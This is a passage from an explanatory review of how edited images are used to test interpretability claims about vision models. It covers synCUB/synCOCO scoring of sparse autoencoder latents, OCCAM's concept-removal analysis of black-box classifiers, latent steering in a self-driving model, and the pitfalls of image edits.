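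The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where the edits add nothing, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable. The score also doesn't count a latent that was already active and only becomes stronger. Klotz and colleagues accept this because they don't want to reward a latent whose strength encodes several concepts. When they used a matching procedure that accounts for strength, the resulting groups of latents responded less correctly to the edits for nearly every number of latents in the dictionary.

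As a check, Klotz and colleagues also scored an untrained autoencoder with random weights, and purely random activations. The TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both. Three existing measures of autoencoder quality did worse. One hardly changed on either dataset, another hardly changed on CUB, and a third was better for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. The matching score fell clearly but not to zero, because some latents match an attribute by chance, and more do so in a larger dictionary. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's matching score from the trained one's.

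### Larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. TopK keeps the 32 strongest latents for each image, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 32 per image. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The table gives the results on birds by dictionary size. "Best match" is the size with the highest matching score after subtracting the untrained baseline.

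| Type | CLIP: best match | CLIP: TAPAScore | DINOv2: best match | DINOv2: TAPAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | 2,048 | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls less sharply |
| BatchTopK | 512 | Rises and falls with the match | 512 | Fairly stable |
| JumpReLU | Still rising at 4,096 | Roughly level | 4,096 | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls moderately |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Rises and falls with the match | 256 | Highest at the largest sizes |

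On everyday scenes with CLIP, matching improved up to about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off. The TAPAScore also rose up to that point, then fell for TopK and BatchTopK. For JumpReLU it fell only at 4,096 latents, and for Matryoshka it peaked at 2,048 but was lower overall. With DINOv2 there was only a mild decline at the largest sizes.

A larger dictionary can therefore make the names look better while the latents respond less correctly to edits, though not with every type or model. Klotz and colleagues conclude that matching and response largely agree. This holds for the birds, where configurations with better matching also tended to have a higher TAPAScore, but on everyday scenes the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single latents.

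One likely reason for the mismatch is that a large dictionary has more narrow latents. Several of them may each cover the striped bellies of one species and together match the labels well, yet all may stay inactive when the stripes appear on a different species. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Overfitting may also contribute, since CUB is a small dataset. On CUB, larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries were worse at reconstructing embeddings they hadn't been trained on.

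Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but even their largest dictionary is small compared with Sparse CLIP's 55,296 features. Their advice applies best to autoencoders trained on datasets similar in size to theirs.

They also measured how often an edit changed the groups for attributes it wasn't meant to affect. This happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB, rates they consider low. But with CUB's 312 attributes, 21% would be about 65 unintended changes per edit. Some of these changes are legitimate, because turning a bird's crown yellow also puts more yellow on its head. Others may come from flaws in the edit or from wrongly named latents.

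The top images sometimes show that a name is wrong. The top images for the latent matched to "sports ball" were four tennis scenes, one with no visible ball. A group matched to "orange upperparts" was also active on birds with orange underparts, so "orange" would have been a better name.

### OCCAM removes concepts and watches the prediction

Klotz and colleagues measure latents inside a model. In May 2026, Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, applied image editing to classifiers whose insides are out of reach, such as those offered through an online service. OCCAM needs only the classifier's output:

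1. A multimodal language model, Gemma 3, lists concepts it finds in the image, without a fixed vocabulary.
2. A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines each one. OCCAM drops any concept that SAM 3 can't outline.
3. An inpainting model, LaMa, removes one concept at a time and fills the gap.
4. The concept's score is the classifier's confidence in its original answer before the removal, minus its confidence afterwards.
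5. An ontology links each class, image and concept to the measured drops, so that a language model can query it and write a report on the whole class.

The links between concepts and classes in this ontology come from the classifier's behaviour, unlike the relations in WordNet. For example, a query can return how many macaw images contain a beak and how far the classifier's confidence falls on average without it.

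Russo and colleagues used 15,380 Broden images to compare OCCAM with CE-FAM, which finds concept regions from a classifier's activations. They removed the regions each method found and measured how much of its original confidence the classifier lost.

| Classifier | Average loss, CE-FAM | Average loss, OCCAM | Largest loss per image, CE-FAM | Largest loss per image, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.2% | 47.2% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
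| ResNet18 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.2% | 49.7% | 87.0% | 96.2% |

OCCAM found usable regions in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM. The losses in confidence aren't adjusted for the size of the removed region. Removing most of a picture would lower almost any classifier's confidence, so removing a random region of the same size would be a useful control.

In another experiment, Russo and colleagues ranked concepts for CLIP and SigLIP, adjusting for size, then removed the top three one at a time. One CLIP model's accuracy fell from 69% to 23%, then 11%, then 7%. SigLIP's fell from 78% to 29%, then 17%, then 14%. They take this as a sign that SigLIP relies on evidence that is more widely spread.

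For five classes, four language models and 30 people also rated how well each report was grounded in a set of images. On a scale from 1 to 5, reports written with the ontology averaged 4.78, compared with 4.31 for those written from plain text summaries and 4.23 for those written from the same statistics in a simple structured file. The ratings show that the reports fit the images, but people who see only the images can't judge whether a report describes the classifier.

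One report concluded that the classifier recognises macaws mainly by "parrot", "avian", "tropical_bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and hardly by the beak or eyes. But the first four names probably cover the same region of the image, the whole bird. Removing that region gives the same result whichever name is used, so OCCAM can't show which of the four describes what the classifier uses. The finding may mean little more than that the classifier has trouble recognising a macaw when the whole bird has been removed.

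### Encoding a concept and depending on it

synCUB and OCCAM both edit images, but they support different claims.

| Test | What changes | What is measured | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| synCUB, synCOCO | One concept in the image | Latents matched to the concept | The latents encode the concept |
| OCCAM | One region of the image | The classifier's confidence | The prediction depends on what was in the region |
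| Ablation or steering | A unit | The model's output | The prediction depends on the unit |

OCCAM doesn't show which unit, if any, encodes the concept. The insertion and deletion scores for Language-Anchored Decomposition belong in the last row, because they measure the effect of adding or removing directions inside the classifier.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a model that plans a car's path from one front camera. They tested both what its latents encode and whether the model depends on those same latents. They turned green lights red and added stop signs or pedestrians to the images, and recorded which latents changed most. They then strengthened those latents without editing the image and measured the change in braking.

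If a latent that rises at a red light also makes the car brake, the change in the latent and the change in braking should have the same sign. They did in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some latents that respond to the edits don't clearly lead to braking. A latent may therefore be correctly named "red light" and still be a poor way to control the car.

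Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, reverse the procedure by strengthening or weakening a latent and using a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image. The images that activated one latent most suggested pale tail feathers, but they could also fit the tail's position or a bird in flight. Strengthening the latent turned the tail white in the decoded images, which favours a name about colour.

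Gu and colleagues tested whether such images help by having a language model predict which of two similar photographs would activate a latent more. Given strongly and weakly activating examples, the model was right 67.9% to 76.9% of the time. Adding the decoded images raised its accuracy in seven of eight settings, but by at most 1.8 percentage points. The method is better for suggesting a name than for confirming one. When they checked their changes to latents for individual image patches, only 64.4% of the changes had moved the latent in the intended direction.

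### What edited images can get wrong

Many edits fail. Klotz and colleagues checked their edits with a classifier, then looked at the object removals it had accepted and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. The final synCOCO contains only pairs that a person approved. In synCUB, people reviewed only the pairs the classifier had flagged, and a later check suggests about 10% of the others are faulty.

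An edit can also change parts of the image that look untouched. Many editors compress the whole picture with an autoencoder and then rebuild it. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) found that this step alone leaves a trace across the background. If only one image in a pair has the trace, a unit may respond to the trace instead of the stripes. Gu and colleagues avoid this by comparing each altered image with an unaltered one from the same decoder. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes another safeguard, aligning the two images and counting the changed pixels inside and outside the intended region.

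Removing an object also means inventing what was behind it. In *OCCAM*, Russo and colleagues argue that artefacts don't explain their results, because the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, was only 0.76 on Broden. But this measure compares whole sets, so it can miss a flaw in a single image. Russo and colleagues excluded only regions that covered at least 99% of the picture. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) excluded regions above 30%, because the editor can invent much of the scene when filling larger gaps. They also had 14 people check that the objects were gone.

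Some attributes are hard to change separately. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method whose edits to faces changed hair colour, gender and make-up together. For medical images, *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) warns that changing how fluid around the lungs looks on an X-ray isn't the same as changing the patient's disease, and that even a convincing edit may combine findings that never occur together in a real patient.

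The choice of concepts limits these tests too. Klotz and colleagues can test only attributes that people have annotated, and wrong annotations lead to wrong groups of latents. Rare attributes are also difficult; for example, none of the top images for "purple underparts" showed purple underparts. OCCAM has no fixed list, but its language model has to propose the concept and its segmentation model has to outline it, so it can't test lighting, image style or other cues that have no outline.

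Anyone testing a name should therefore edit the likely alternatives as well as the named concept. For the "striped belly" unit, one set of edits would add stripes to species without them, and another would keep the stripes but change the species or replace the reeds. If the unit activates in the first set and stays active in the second, the species and the background are unlikely explanations.
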